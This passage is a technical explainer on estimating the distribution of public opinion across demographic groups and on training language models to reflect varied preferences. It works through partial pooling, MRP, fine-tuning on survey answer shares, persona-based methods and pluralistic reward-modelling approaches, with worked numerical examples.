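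The restriction therefore discards the disagreement within cells that a distributional target is meant to record. It removes a cell that splits 60–40 but keeps a cell with only one respondent, because a single answer counts as unanimous.

Zhu and colleagues defend the filter with an experiment on a small language model. The model predicted 44.3% of answers correctly before training, 47.9% after training on the filtered data, and 46.5% after training on data that kept the divided profiles and used each one's majority answer. But both versions of the data reduced every profile to one answer, so the experiment did not test keeping each answer's share. The researchers also appear to have drawn the test answers from the filtered data, which would favour the stricter filter. Across topics, accuracy was lowest where people disagreed most, with a correlation of −0.86 between accuracy and entropy.

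### Borrowing information from other cells

Partial pooling keeps the disagreement and makes small cells usable by combining their answers with information from the rest of the survey. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto describe the simplest version as a weighted average of a group's own data and the overall mean. The weight depends on how many people the group contains and how much groups differ. With a prediction for each cell in place of the overall mean, the formula is:

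estimate = w × (share in the cell) + (1 − w) × (predicted share)

w = τ² / (τ² + s² / n)

Here τ is the typical distance between a cell's true share and its prediction, s² is the variance of a single answer (about 0.25 when opinion is fairly evenly split), and n is the number of people in the cell.

Suppose a survey includes 25 low-income Republicans under 30, and 15 of them (60%) want more government assistance. The prediction for this group based on everyone else's answers is 40%, and such predictions typically differ from the true share by 10 points.

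1. The sampling variance is 0.25 / 25 = 0.01.
2. The variance between cells is 0.10² = 0.01.
3. The weight is w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5.
4. The estimate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

If the assumptions hold, the margin of error falls from about 20 points to about 14. With more respondents, the cell's own answers count for more:

| People in the cell | Weight on their answers | Estimate, if 60% of them say yes |
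|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 259 | 0.91 | 58% |

The developer estimates τ from the spread across all the cells. If true shares were typically only 5 points from their predictions, the weight for a cell of 25 people would fall to 0.2 and the estimate to 44%. The method assumes that the cells' departures from their predictions follow a single bell curve, so every cell is equally likely to be unusual before its answers are considered.

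### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) combines partial pooling with population counts. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, calls it the dominant method for estimating opinion in areas too small for a survey to measure directly. The regression step predicts each cell's answers from its attributes. In a basic version of the model that Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, set out:

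log-odds of "yes" = baseline + income effect + age effect + party effect

The log-odds of a share p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the baseline is −0.4 and the effects are +0.5 for low income, +0.3 for being under 30 and −0.8 for Republicans, the log-odds for low-income Republicans under 30 sum to −0.4, which corresponds to a share of 40%. The model can make this prediction even for a cell with no respondents, because it estimates the effects from respondents in other cells who are low-income, under 30 or Republican. It also applies partial pooling to the effects, pulling those based on few people most strongly towards the average.

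In this basic version, a cell's own answers affect its estimate only through the three effects. If the developer adds a term for each combination of income, age and party, the estimate can move towards the cell's own answers, as in the calculation above. Gao and colleagues also based each age group's estimate partly on other age groups, mainly the neighbouring one, reasoning that people of similar ages tend to think alike. This reduced bias in simulations where older people were under-represented.

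Poststratification then combines cells into larger groups, weighting each cell by its population size. Suppose the population has 4 million low-income Republicans under 30, of whom 50% want more assistance, and 6 million Democrats in the same income and age group, of whom 75% do. The share for low-income people under 30 is (4 × 50% + 6 × 75%) / 10 = 65%, even if the survey reached equal numbers from each party.

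This step assumes that the people who answered are typical of their cell. If young Republicans who join survey panels trust the government more than those who don't, population counts will not correct the error.

A question with several possible answers needs a probability for each answer instead of a single "yes" share. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) extends this to several questions at once by treating every combination of answers as a separate outcome. A developer could then estimate how many people want both more assistance and lower taxes. But the number of outcomes grows quickly, and three questions with four answers each produce 64 combinations.

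### Real differences that pooling hides

Pooling improves the estimate for a typical cell but can worsen it for an unusual one. In the example with 25 people per cell, it cuts the typical error from 10 points to 7. But if the true share among low-income Republicans under 30 is 60%, the pooled estimate would average 50% over many surveys, and its typical error would be about 11 points, slightly more than the error from using the 25 answers alone. With these numbers, pooling increases the typical error whenever a cell's true share is more than about 17 points from its prediction.

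It can also weaken a pattern that runs across several cells, such as the party gap on corporate power, which is far wider among high earners than among low earners. A model that only adds an income effect and a party effect gives both income groups the same party gap. For simplicity, the table uses percentage points instead of log-odds. It also assumes that each cell's respondents match its true share.

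| | Party gap, lowest earners | Party gap, highest earners |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's figures | 2 points | 39 points |
| Income and party effects only | about 20 | about 20 |
| With a term for each combination, weight of 0.5 on the cell's answers | about 11 | about 30 |

*Reevaluating Machine Learning for MRP* warns that leaving out important combinations can make estimates worse. Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, included many such combinations to estimate turnout and voting in small groups. Estimates for individual cells in such work remain uncertain. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Deep Interactions with MRP*, lists one replication with a mixed result. It found the same general pattern of income and voting but differences in particular states.

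A developer can check for excessive smoothing by comparing the model's estimates with people's own answers in the largest cells, where those answers are fairly reliable. If the estimates are repeatedly outside the margin of error, the model is probably missing a term. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting cell sizes and pooling assumptions. They also recommend checking questions on which groups agree, because a model can produce false differences as well as obscure real ones.

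### When no census counts the cells

Poststratification needs a population count for every cell, but Marbach points out that censuses rarely record party, and privacy rules limit what they publish about small areas. A developer may know that 30% of a state's adults have low incomes and 40% are Republicans without knowing how many are both. The overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 30% of adults, and would be 12% if income and party were unrelated.

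Marbach calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the known totals allow. Suppose everyone in the state belongs to either the lower or the upper income group, and the four combinations of income and party have Pew's 2019 shares on corporate power (71% and 52% for Republicans, 73% and 91% for Democrats). The statewide share who think corporations have too much power is then between 70% and 81%, depending on how income and party overlap. Assuming that income and party are unrelated gives 74%. If the party gap were the same number of points in both income groups, every possible overlap would give the same figure.

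Researchers more often fill in the missing counts from a national survey, for example by predicting party from age, gender and education. This assumes that the survey reflects how these attributes are related in the population, and usually that the relationship is the same everywhere. Marbach tested the ranges on Swiss referendums, where the results are known. They were narrow enough to distinguish areas of higher support from areas of lower support, and often more accurate than estimates based only on the available census table. The ranges cover only uncertainty about the population counts, so the developer still has to add the survey's sampling error.

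## Fitting a model to survey distributions

If a survey has already asked the right people a question, a developer can look up the share who gave each answer and does not need a model to predict it. Prediction matters for questions that no survey has asked and for groups whose answers no survey has reported separately.

One option is to train a language model on survey questions with known answer shares until its probabilities match them, then ask it new questions. This requires a lot of survey data and a model whose weights the developer can change. Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and build the distribution at the time of use, by having the model answer in the role of many different kinds of people and averaging the results. This requires only population statistics, so it can be used where nobody has run a relevant survey. Training on people's comparisons of two responses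 is a separate problem, because comparisons don't record answer shares.

### A loss that is lowest at the true shares

To read a distribution from a language model, researchers give it a question with lettered options and record the probability of each letter as the next token, or piece of text. They rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1. Jo trains the model to minimise the cross-entropy between people's shares, P, and the model's shares, Q:

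loss = −Σ over questions and answers of P(answer | question) × log Q(answer | question)

For each question, the loss has two parts:

loss = entropy of P + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy of P depends only on how people answered, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's shares equal the population's. On the education-spending question, with rounded shares of 54%, 34%, 8% and 4%, it works out as follows:

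| Model's shares | Loss |
|---|---|
| 54–34–8–4, the same as the public's | 1.03 |
| 34–54–8–4 | 1.12 |
| 25–25–25–25 | 1.39 |
| 97–1–1–1 | 2.13 |

The last model has the right favourite but the highest loss, because it gives almost no probability to answers that 46% of people chose.

If the developer trained on the most common answer alone, the loss would be lowest when the model gave that answer 100% of the time. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared training on the most common answer with training on the share of people who gave each answer, using Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model's average Wasserstein distance from Americans' answers was 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on the most common answers and 0.106 after training on the shares. The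 researchers also tried training on 100 copies of each question, each with a single answer, assigned in proportion to the shares. The distance was then 0.107, which makes sense because the loss summed over the copies has nearly the same formula as the loss on the shares.

Minimising Wasserstein distance has not worked better than minimising cross-entropy, even though only Wasserstein distance takes the order of the answers into account. Suh's team ended up with similar Wasserstein distances whichever they trained on, and a second team, described below, got clearly worse results with Wasserstein distance.

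Because the loss measures fit to the survey rather than to the population, the model reproduces sampling error and any bias from unrepresentative panels. Wu and Bodhwani add that no training method can recover an answer the survey didn't offer.

### What one small model learned and lost

Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model, on 70% of the 1,506 questions in OpinionQA, a benchmark built from Pew surveys, and kept 15% for the final test.

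| Version of the model | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, on test questions | 0.13 |

Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. It can't change which answer is most probable. Choosing the best temperature for each question requires knowing the true answers, so the method behind the 0.11 figure can serve only as a benchmark. A single temperature for all questions achieved more than half the improvement that fine-tuning did. Much of the model's original error was therefore probably overconfidence, which a developer can reduce without teaching the model anything about public opinion.

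Jo also trained the model on one of eight Pew survey topics at a time and tested it on the others. Results improved for nearly every pair of topics. The largest gains were from COVID to trust in institutions, from politics to trust, and from technology companies to the culture around technology. This suggests that the model learned real links between subjects, though some of the transfer could also come from learning that people's answers are generally spread out.

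Open-ended answers were harder to fit. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each with answers from 100 people, and applied the same loss to every token of an answer. Training on a tenth of the questions lowered the average total variation distance on the test questions only from 0.74 to 0.67. On about 20% of the test questions, the model still produced none of the answers people gave.

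Both kinds of training had side effects. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on nearly all of the 15 reported subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Flatter probabilities alone wouldn't lower the score, which counts only the model's top answer, so the training must have changed which answer came first. Jo suspects that practice with lettered opinion questions disrupted the model's handling of letters in general. Training on *Family Feud* raised the MMLU scores but damaged creative writing. The model cut off about one story in three and left the punchlines out of its jokes. Such a small model may be unusually easy to damage, but a developer would be wise to keep the opinion predictor separate from the assistant that talks to users.

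### New questions and new groups

Suh and colleagues worked on a larger scale with SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys, with separate answer shares for 22 groups such as Republicans or people with incomes under $30,000. They tested four models on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

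Llama-3-70B had the best result on OpinionQA, where training reduced the distance between its answer distribution and the survey's from 0.138 to 0.094. A uniform guess scores 0.178, and resampling the survey's own respondents gives 0.031, roughly the best any model could do. Across the four models, training cut the distance by 32–40% compared with the best prompt. (The paper's summary gives 32–46%, which its table of averages doesn't support.) The gains were about as large on the General Social Survey, so the models had not just learned Pew's style of question.

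Putting survey data in the prompt did not work as well as training. When the researchers showed Llama-3-70B the group's real shares on five similar questions, its distance was 0.166, worse than with no examples. Chat models also started at a disadvantage. The chat version of Llama-2-7B put most of its probability on one answer letter, so its distance before training was 0.308, well above that of the uniform guess. Training reduced it to 0.109.

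The results for individual groups cover some that were missing from the training data. These are for the basic Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA:

| Group | In the training data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | Yes | 0.162 | 0.091 |
| Income $30,000–$50,000 | No | 0.144 | 0.094 |
| Income $50,000–$75,000 | No | 0.153 | 0.098 |
| Income $100,000 or more | Yes | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| Aged 18–29 | No | 0.185 | 0.096 |
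| Aged 65 or over | No | 0.195 | 0.115 |
| Democrats | Yes | 0.172 | 0.099 |
| Republicans | Yes | 0.196 | 0.105 |

The model did about as well on the new groups as on the familiar ones, but this test was easier than the word "new" suggests. The training data already included people over 65, labeled as Republicans, Protestants or Southerners rather than by age.

On a yes/no question, a distance of 0.10 is an error of 10 percentage points. This is small compared with the 39-point gap between the parties on Pew's questions about political values, but as large as the average gap between age groups. The model could therefore miss a typical age difference altogether. Every group was also defined by a single attribute, and Suh's team leave open whether the model can predict combinations such as low-income Republicans.

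More data should help, but slowly. A quarter of the training data produced 72–78% of the total improvement. Extending the trend, the researchers estimate that one of the models, Mistral-7B, would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07.

### How much depends on naming the right group

A model can get closer to every group's answers just by learning how people in general respond to surveys. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven models on the World Values Survey to predict whole countries' answers, then tested them with the correct country in the prompt and again with a random one.

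The table shows their scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight African countries that were not in the training data. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

| | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| Trained, random country named | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| Trained, correct country named | 0.881 | 0.783 |

When the prompt named a random country, about three quarters of the improvement on familiar questions and more than four fifths on new ones remained, so only the rest depended on the country itself. The models' predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

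New questions were harder to predict than new countries, which is a problem for developers who want to use the model on questions no survey has asked. Shuffling the answer options lowered the 0.881 score to 0.820, so some of what the model learned depended on the order of the options. Cao and colleagues caution against relying on language models to simulate survey distributions yet, even models trained for it. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Suh's largest model dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

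Suh's team looked for the same problem within the United States by comparing the model's predictions for one group with the real answers of another. After training, the predictions for one education level were close to the real answers of people with similar education, and the gap grew as the education levels moved apart, as it does between the real answers of those groups. The untrained model didn't show this pattern. The trained model is therefore using the label, but this check doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from it.

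### Building a distribution from imagined people

Modular Pluralism, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses six copies of a language model instead of training on survey answers. Each copy is trained on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text, from either news or Reddit, and writes a comment on the question. Another model turns each comment into answer probabilities, and the method averages these probabilities. Jo objects that the method assumes each copy represents its community well, which is hard to test.

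Suh and colleagues tested a version that picks the comment best suited to the group. It was wrong about a group's most common answer 56% of the time, compared with 73% for a plain prompt. But its Wasserstein distance from the group's actual distribution of answers was 0.285, much worse than that of a uniform guess.

*Demographic Pluralism* replaces the six communities with demographic groups. One of its examples is a survey question in Pakistan about whether protecting the environment should take priority over growth and jobs. The method has four steps:

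1. **Choose attributes.** Age and gender are always included. A language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant, and here it chose religion.
2. **Form groups.** The method combines every value of the chosen attributes and multiplies their national shares to estimate each group's size. It drops combinations with a share of zero, and a language model removes any it considers implausible. This left four groups in the example: Muslim men and women, aged 15–64 and 65 or over.
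3. **Generate perspectives.** For each group, a model invents a typical person and up to three opinions that such a person might hold. For women aged 15–64 it invented Aisha, a 25-year-old student, with two opinions that put the environment first and one that put jobs first.
4. **Average.** The model answers the survey question from each perspective. Aisha's three sets of probabilities average to 34% "completely agree", 30% "mostly agree", 17% "mostly disagree" and 19% "completely disagree". The method then averages across the groups.

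The final estimate was 28–32–23–17, very close to the survey's 30–30–23–16, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.019. Modular Pluralism gave 24–50–9–17. This is a showcase example, and the method's average distance over the full test set was much higher, between 0.27 and 0.29 depending on the model.

That test set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,088 questions from surveys in 131 countries. On it and a smaller set of health and environment questions, the method's Jensen–Shannon distance was 8.4–26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's across four models. The researchers also compared it with Cao's training method, using 730 questions for training and 1,191 others for the test:

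| Model | Plain prompt | Trained on survey shares | Demographic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.394 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.406 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

The demographic-group method, which requires no training, scored better than training on three of the four models, but the best score in the table came from a trained model, Mistral-7B. A developer with survey data could choose to train that model. Training made Qwen2.5-7B worse than a plain prompt did, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the approach. Cao's team also had trouble training an earlier Qwen model. The main advantage of the demographic-group method is that it gave similar results on every model and needed no survey answers.

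### Where the improvement comes from

The researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With Qwen2.5-7B on the full test set, the complete method had a distance of 0.268. Several viewpoints without any demographic groups gave 0.306. Demographic groups with one viewpoint each gave 0.385, hardly better than the plain prompt's 0.391. Most of the gain on this test set therefore depends on having several opinions per group. (On the health and environment questions, choosing the attributes to suit each question mattered most.)

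Nobody has measured how common those opinions are. The method counts them equally, so a group with two opposing opinions contributes a 50–50 split even if 90% of its real members are on one side. This may work well on average because opinion is often divided. In 57% of the test set's country–question pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. The gain over Modular Pluralism was about three times as large on those pairs as on the rest. The baselines do not include a uniform guess, which would show how much of the improvement comes just from spreading probability across the answers.

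### How multiplying shares misstates cell sizes

The second step assumes that attributes are unrelated. In the paper's Belgian example, the method applies one national figure for university-level education, 46%, to both Christian men aged 15–64 and Christian men aged 65 or over. That figure comes from adults aged 25–64, yet the younger group includes 15-year-olds.

Suppose 20% of a population is 65 or over, 40% has a degree, and older people are less likely to have one. The last column gives the level of support for a policy in each cell.

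| Cell | True size | Size from multiplying | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, graduate | 4% | 8% | 70% |
| 65 or over, not a graduate | 16% | 12% | 40% |
| Under 65, graduate | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Under 65, not a graduate | 44% | 48% | 50% |

Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of 8% for older graduates (0.2 × 0.4), twice their true share. Estimated national support is then 47.2% instead of the true 45.6%. The error in the total is small here, but the estimated number of older graduates who support the policy is twice the true number.

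### Why equal weights did better

Weighting all four cells equally would put support at 50%, which is further from the truth than the estimate from either set of cell sizes. In *Demographic Pluralism*, however, equal weights did slightly better overall than population weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.268 for equal weights and 0.275 for population weights, and the difference was below 0.01 in every comparison.

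If the predictions for each group and the group sizes were both right, population weights would reproduce the national distribution exactly. Equal weights can therefore do better only when the predictions or the sizes are wrong. The researchers say larger groups tended to have larger errors, so population weights gave the worst predictions the most influence. The evidence for this is weak, since the strongest correlation between a group's size and its error was 0.14, and in richer countries on the main test set it was very slightly negative. The researchers also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers, so a correct prediction for a group with unusual views would count as an error. The misstated cell sizes could also be part of the explanation.

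In a related experiment, population shares did better than equal weights. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) prompted models to act as people who especially prize one of ten values, such as power or tradition, and mixed the answers into a simulated population. Mixing by the shares found in human studies, with an unprompted model standing in for the 53% of people who have no dominant value, scored 82.8 on average for matching the human pattern, against 79.4 for equal weights. Neither this result nor the earlier one supports equal weights as a general rule, and the two don't directly conflict, because this score measures how the ten values relate to each other, not how many people give each answer.

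### A list of attributes without income

*Demographic Pluralism* uses attributes for which many countries publish figures. It leaves out income and party, and it divides age into only two bands, split at 65. The method as published therefore can't estimate what low-income Americans or adults under 30 think. Education partly stands in for income, but people with the same degree, such as a retired teacher and a well-paid manager, may have different incomes.

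A developer working only on the United States could add income and narrower age bands, for which figures exist. Multiplying the separate shares for age and income would assume that 20-year-olds are as likely to have high incomes as 50-year-olds, so the developer should use joint counts where possible, from a census or, for party, a survey. The model would also have to predict, without using any survey answers, that the differences between richer and poorer people's views can run in opposite directions in the two parties.

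## Learning varied preferences from comparisons

Most alignment data consist of choices between two responses rather than answers to surveys. Pooling these choices gives a developer a win rate for each pair of responses, but very different populations can have identical win rates. Suppose two towns each split evenly into two camps, which rank three responses as follows:

| | One half's ranking | The other half's ranking | People whose first choice is B |
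|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | A, B, C | C, B, A | 0% |
| Southtown | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50% |

In both towns, every response wins exactly half its comparisons with each of the others. B is everyone's second choice in Northtown and half the population's favourite in Southtown, but a developer could not use pooled data to work out which town it came from, however much they collected. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, conclude from cases like this that pooled win rates are not enough to make a model give every response in proportion to the number of people who rank it first.

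### Linking answers from the same person

A developer can tell the towns apart by recording which answers came from the same person. Everyone in Northtown who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but nobody in Southtown holds both preferences. An anonymous number for each rater is enough, but each rater has to judge at least two pairs. Asking people to pick the best of all three responses would also work.

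Labels such as income or party help only if the groups have different preferences. If each camp in Southtown contained equal numbers of rich and poor people, every win rate would again be 50% among both the rich and the poor.

Linked answers also help measure how strong people's preferences are. Pooled comparisons cannot reveal average utility when people always pick their favourite, and Shirali and colleagues show that this is also true when people choose with some noise. For example, a population might have three equally common types of people, two that value option A one point more than option B and one that values B three points more than A. With Bradley–Terry noise, these types choose A 73%, 73% and 5% of the time. A therefore wins 50.3% of comparisons, even though people value B a third of a point more on average. A would also win 50.3% of comparisons if everyone were almost indifferent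 but slightly preferred A.

Repeated answers would separate these two populations. With the three types, the same person would pick A twice in a row 36% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone were almost indifferent. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person and use it to predict what a repeat would show. This gives them an estimate of V, the variance between people in how much more they value A than B. They then add a term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model:

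predicted win rate of A = s(d) + ½ × s″(d) × V

Here d is the average gap in utility, s is the Bradley–Terry curve and s″ is its second derivative. In the example, d is −1/3. Standard DPO uses only s(d), which gives 42%. With the true variance, the extra term raises the prediction to 49%, compared with the actual 50.3%. The correction is approximate, and in a simulation, a correction stronger than the theory implies worked better.

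The aim here is still one policy that maximises average utility. Information about how people differ makes the average more accurate, but the trained model does not reproduce the distribution.

### Why an accurate method can waste most of its data

A developer could go further and have one person of every type judge each comparison. Shirali and colleagues found a training loss for such data that is consistent, meaning that it leads to the best policy as data accumulate. The loss uses only the comparisons on which all types agree.

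This works because of a property of the Bradley–Terry formula. If the types choose independently,

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of the types' gaps)

In the example, all three types agree on A 2.5% of the time and on B 6.9% of the time. The ratio is 0.37, or e^−1, whose exponent matches the sum of the gaps, 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Unanimous choices therefore favour B, which has the higher average utility, but 91% of the comparisons are not unanimous and go unused.

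Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of rater, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. Developers can use all the data if they instead train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores and relabel the comparisons with the average. However, this requires them to know each rater's type and to train and store several models.

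The researchers tested the unanimous-choice method with Llama-3-8B on real chatbot responses, using three invented types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled choices ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous choices. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The test left out the method's main cost, which is paying real raters for comparisons that end in disagreement. For each pair, the researchers redrew the simulated choices until all three types agreed, so they could use every pair.

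### A spread of scores for each response

Other methods try to represent the variation itself. None of the four below needs to know anyone's age, income or party, but they differ in what the data must contain:

| Method | What it learns | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | A range of scores for each response | Ordinary comparisons |
| Pairwise calibration | A few reward models with weights | Several people's votes on each comparison |
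| MaxMin-RLHF | A reward model for each hidden group | Enough evidence to sort the feedback into groups |
| Population-proportional alignment | How often to give each response | Win rates between responses |

Without group labels, a developer still cannot say which part of the result describes low-income adults or Republicans.

Distributional preference learning comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues. In one version, each response's scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation v:

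P(A beats B) = Φ((m of A − m of B) / √(v² of A + v² of B))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training picks the means and spreads that make the observed choices most likely. A response probably has a wide spread if it wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad rivals. Suppose everyone scores B at 0 and C at 2, while A's scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 5. C always beats B, but A beats B only 58% of the time and beats C 42% of the time. Another version of the method gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed list, so it can represent two opposed camps.

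The researchers summarise the variation with r², the fraction of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between responses:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

The rest comes from hidden context, such as who the rater was. The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models had no information about which instruction applied to each comparison.

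| Training data | r², bell curve | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the combined data mixed two standards. But an r² of 0.53 corresponds to mixed data in one version and a single standard in the other, so a developer can't treat r² as an absolute measure of disagreement. It also can't distinguish hidden context from a person's own inconsistency.

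Using the spread of scores can make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard model did so 25% of the time. The list version did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% when it judged each response by the lowest 1% of its scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. This rule suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. But on a contested political question, it would reject any response that a small group strongly dislikes.

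The method also treats the scores of A and B as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B, and it would not distinguish Northtown from Southtown.

### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a weighted set. If 60% of people prefer A to B, reward models holding 60% of the weight should also prefer A. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure the error as:

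error = average over pairs of (weight preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

The developer then uses each reward model to train a separate version of the chatbot. The developer can show users answers from all the versions, let users pick a version, or draw one at random according to its weight.

Giving every annotator a personal reward model would make the error zero, but nobody could afford it. A small set is enough for a good approximation, for the same reason that a small poll is. With 25 randomly chosen annotators and equal weights, the typical error on a pair would be at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needs to grow only in proportion to 1/error. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one step by step:

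1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response.
2. Subtract the current set's predictions from the real shares.
3. Train another reward model on what is left over.
4. Add it to the set, readjust all the weights and repeat.

They tried this with sets of up to eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. The votes came from human annotators in three datasets and from other models in the fourth. The lowest error a single reward model can achieve comes from always siding with the majority. Sets of two to four models had a lower error than that, and the gains levelled off at about six.

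The baseline in this comparison is easy to beat because it counts every majority as 100%. In MultiPref, one of the datasets, an average of 63% of annotators chose the more popular response. A standard reward model also predicts a win rate for each pair, through the Bradley–Terry formula, but the comparison leaves those predictions out. The result shows that a few reward models can represent disagreement that one ranking cannot, but not that they predict vote shares better than a standard reward model.

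The learned reward models also need not correspond to real people. A set of two models, one that ranks A, B, C and another that ranks C, B, A, would be perfectly calibrated for Southtown, yet neither would put B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of two responses can't guarantee the right shares of first choices among three or more. Developers would need rankings of several responses or votes for the best one to do that.

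Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do aim to recover groups. They assume that the population contains a limited number of hidden groups and use expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. It alternates between assigning feedback to the group whose reward model explains it best and refitting each group's reward model to its assigned feedback. They then train one policy to maximise the result for whichever group does worst:

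maximise over policies: the minimum over groups of (group's average reward − penalty for drifting from the starting model)

In one test, researchers constructed a majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. Standard training of GPT-2, a small language model, produced very positive text without regard to length. They also proved a lower bound on the gap between a single reward model and a group's own reward model. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share of the population grows.

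Shirali and colleagues raise a serious objection to MaxMin. Comparisons show the gaps between a group's scores but not their overall level, so they can't show which group is worst off. Suppose one group scores A at 3 and B at 1, and another scores A at 0 and B at 2. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so MaxMin picks B. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its choices, but the lowest scores become 3 for A and 1 for B, so MaxMin picks A. A developer could set each group's zero at its average score for the starting model. MaxMin would then protect the group that gains least from training, which may be reasonable, but the comparisons don't justify this choice of zero.

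Newer methods mostly add assumptions about how people differ. PAL (2025) models each user as a mixture of a few typical preference patterns, while value profiles (2025) summarise a person's past judgments in ordinary language. EM-DPO jointly learns user types and a policy for each type, but Shirali and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find the right types without further assumptions. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that a learned group may predict choices well without matching any real community or stable value.

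### Matching the shares of first choices

Kim and colleagues aim to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Standard RLHF without a drift penalty fails badly at this, and so does Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in comparisons. With two responses, both methods always give the majority's favourite, so a small change in opinion from 50.1% to 49.9% would reverse the output completely. The researchers measure success with a number α, for which every response must satisfy:

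how often the model gives the response / share of people who rank it first ≥ α

An α of 1 means exact proportions. Pooled win rates can't always determine the first-choice shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each rival, so the share who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest win rate. Sometimes these limits are enough to determine the shares. In the earlier example, sixty people ranked the responses A, B, C and forty ranked them B, C, A. The lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. These add up to 100%, as the first-choice shares must, so they are the real shares.

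In Northtown and Southtown, the limit is 50% for every response. A model that gave each response a third of the time would have an α of at least 2/3 in either town. Kim and colleagues similarly estimate the set of populations that fit the win rates and choose a policy close to that set. They also cap how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, based on the group's size.

The method's definition of proportionality counts only first choices. In Northtown, exact proportionality would mean never giving B, although half the people prefer it to A and half prefer it to C. When a broadly acceptable answer matters more, the method has a setting that moves the policy towards a response that beats every other response head to head, if one exists.

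### What existing datasets can show

PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, records several judgments from each person. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and their preferences in a survey. They then held conversations with 21 language models, some on topics they chose, some about values and some on controversial topics. Four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at a time.

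The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses (about 46 per person), each linked to an anonymous profile. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that their samples are fully representative, even the census-matched ones from the US and UK, partly because these are small. Most participants (84%) had used language models before. The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them and on the type of conversation.

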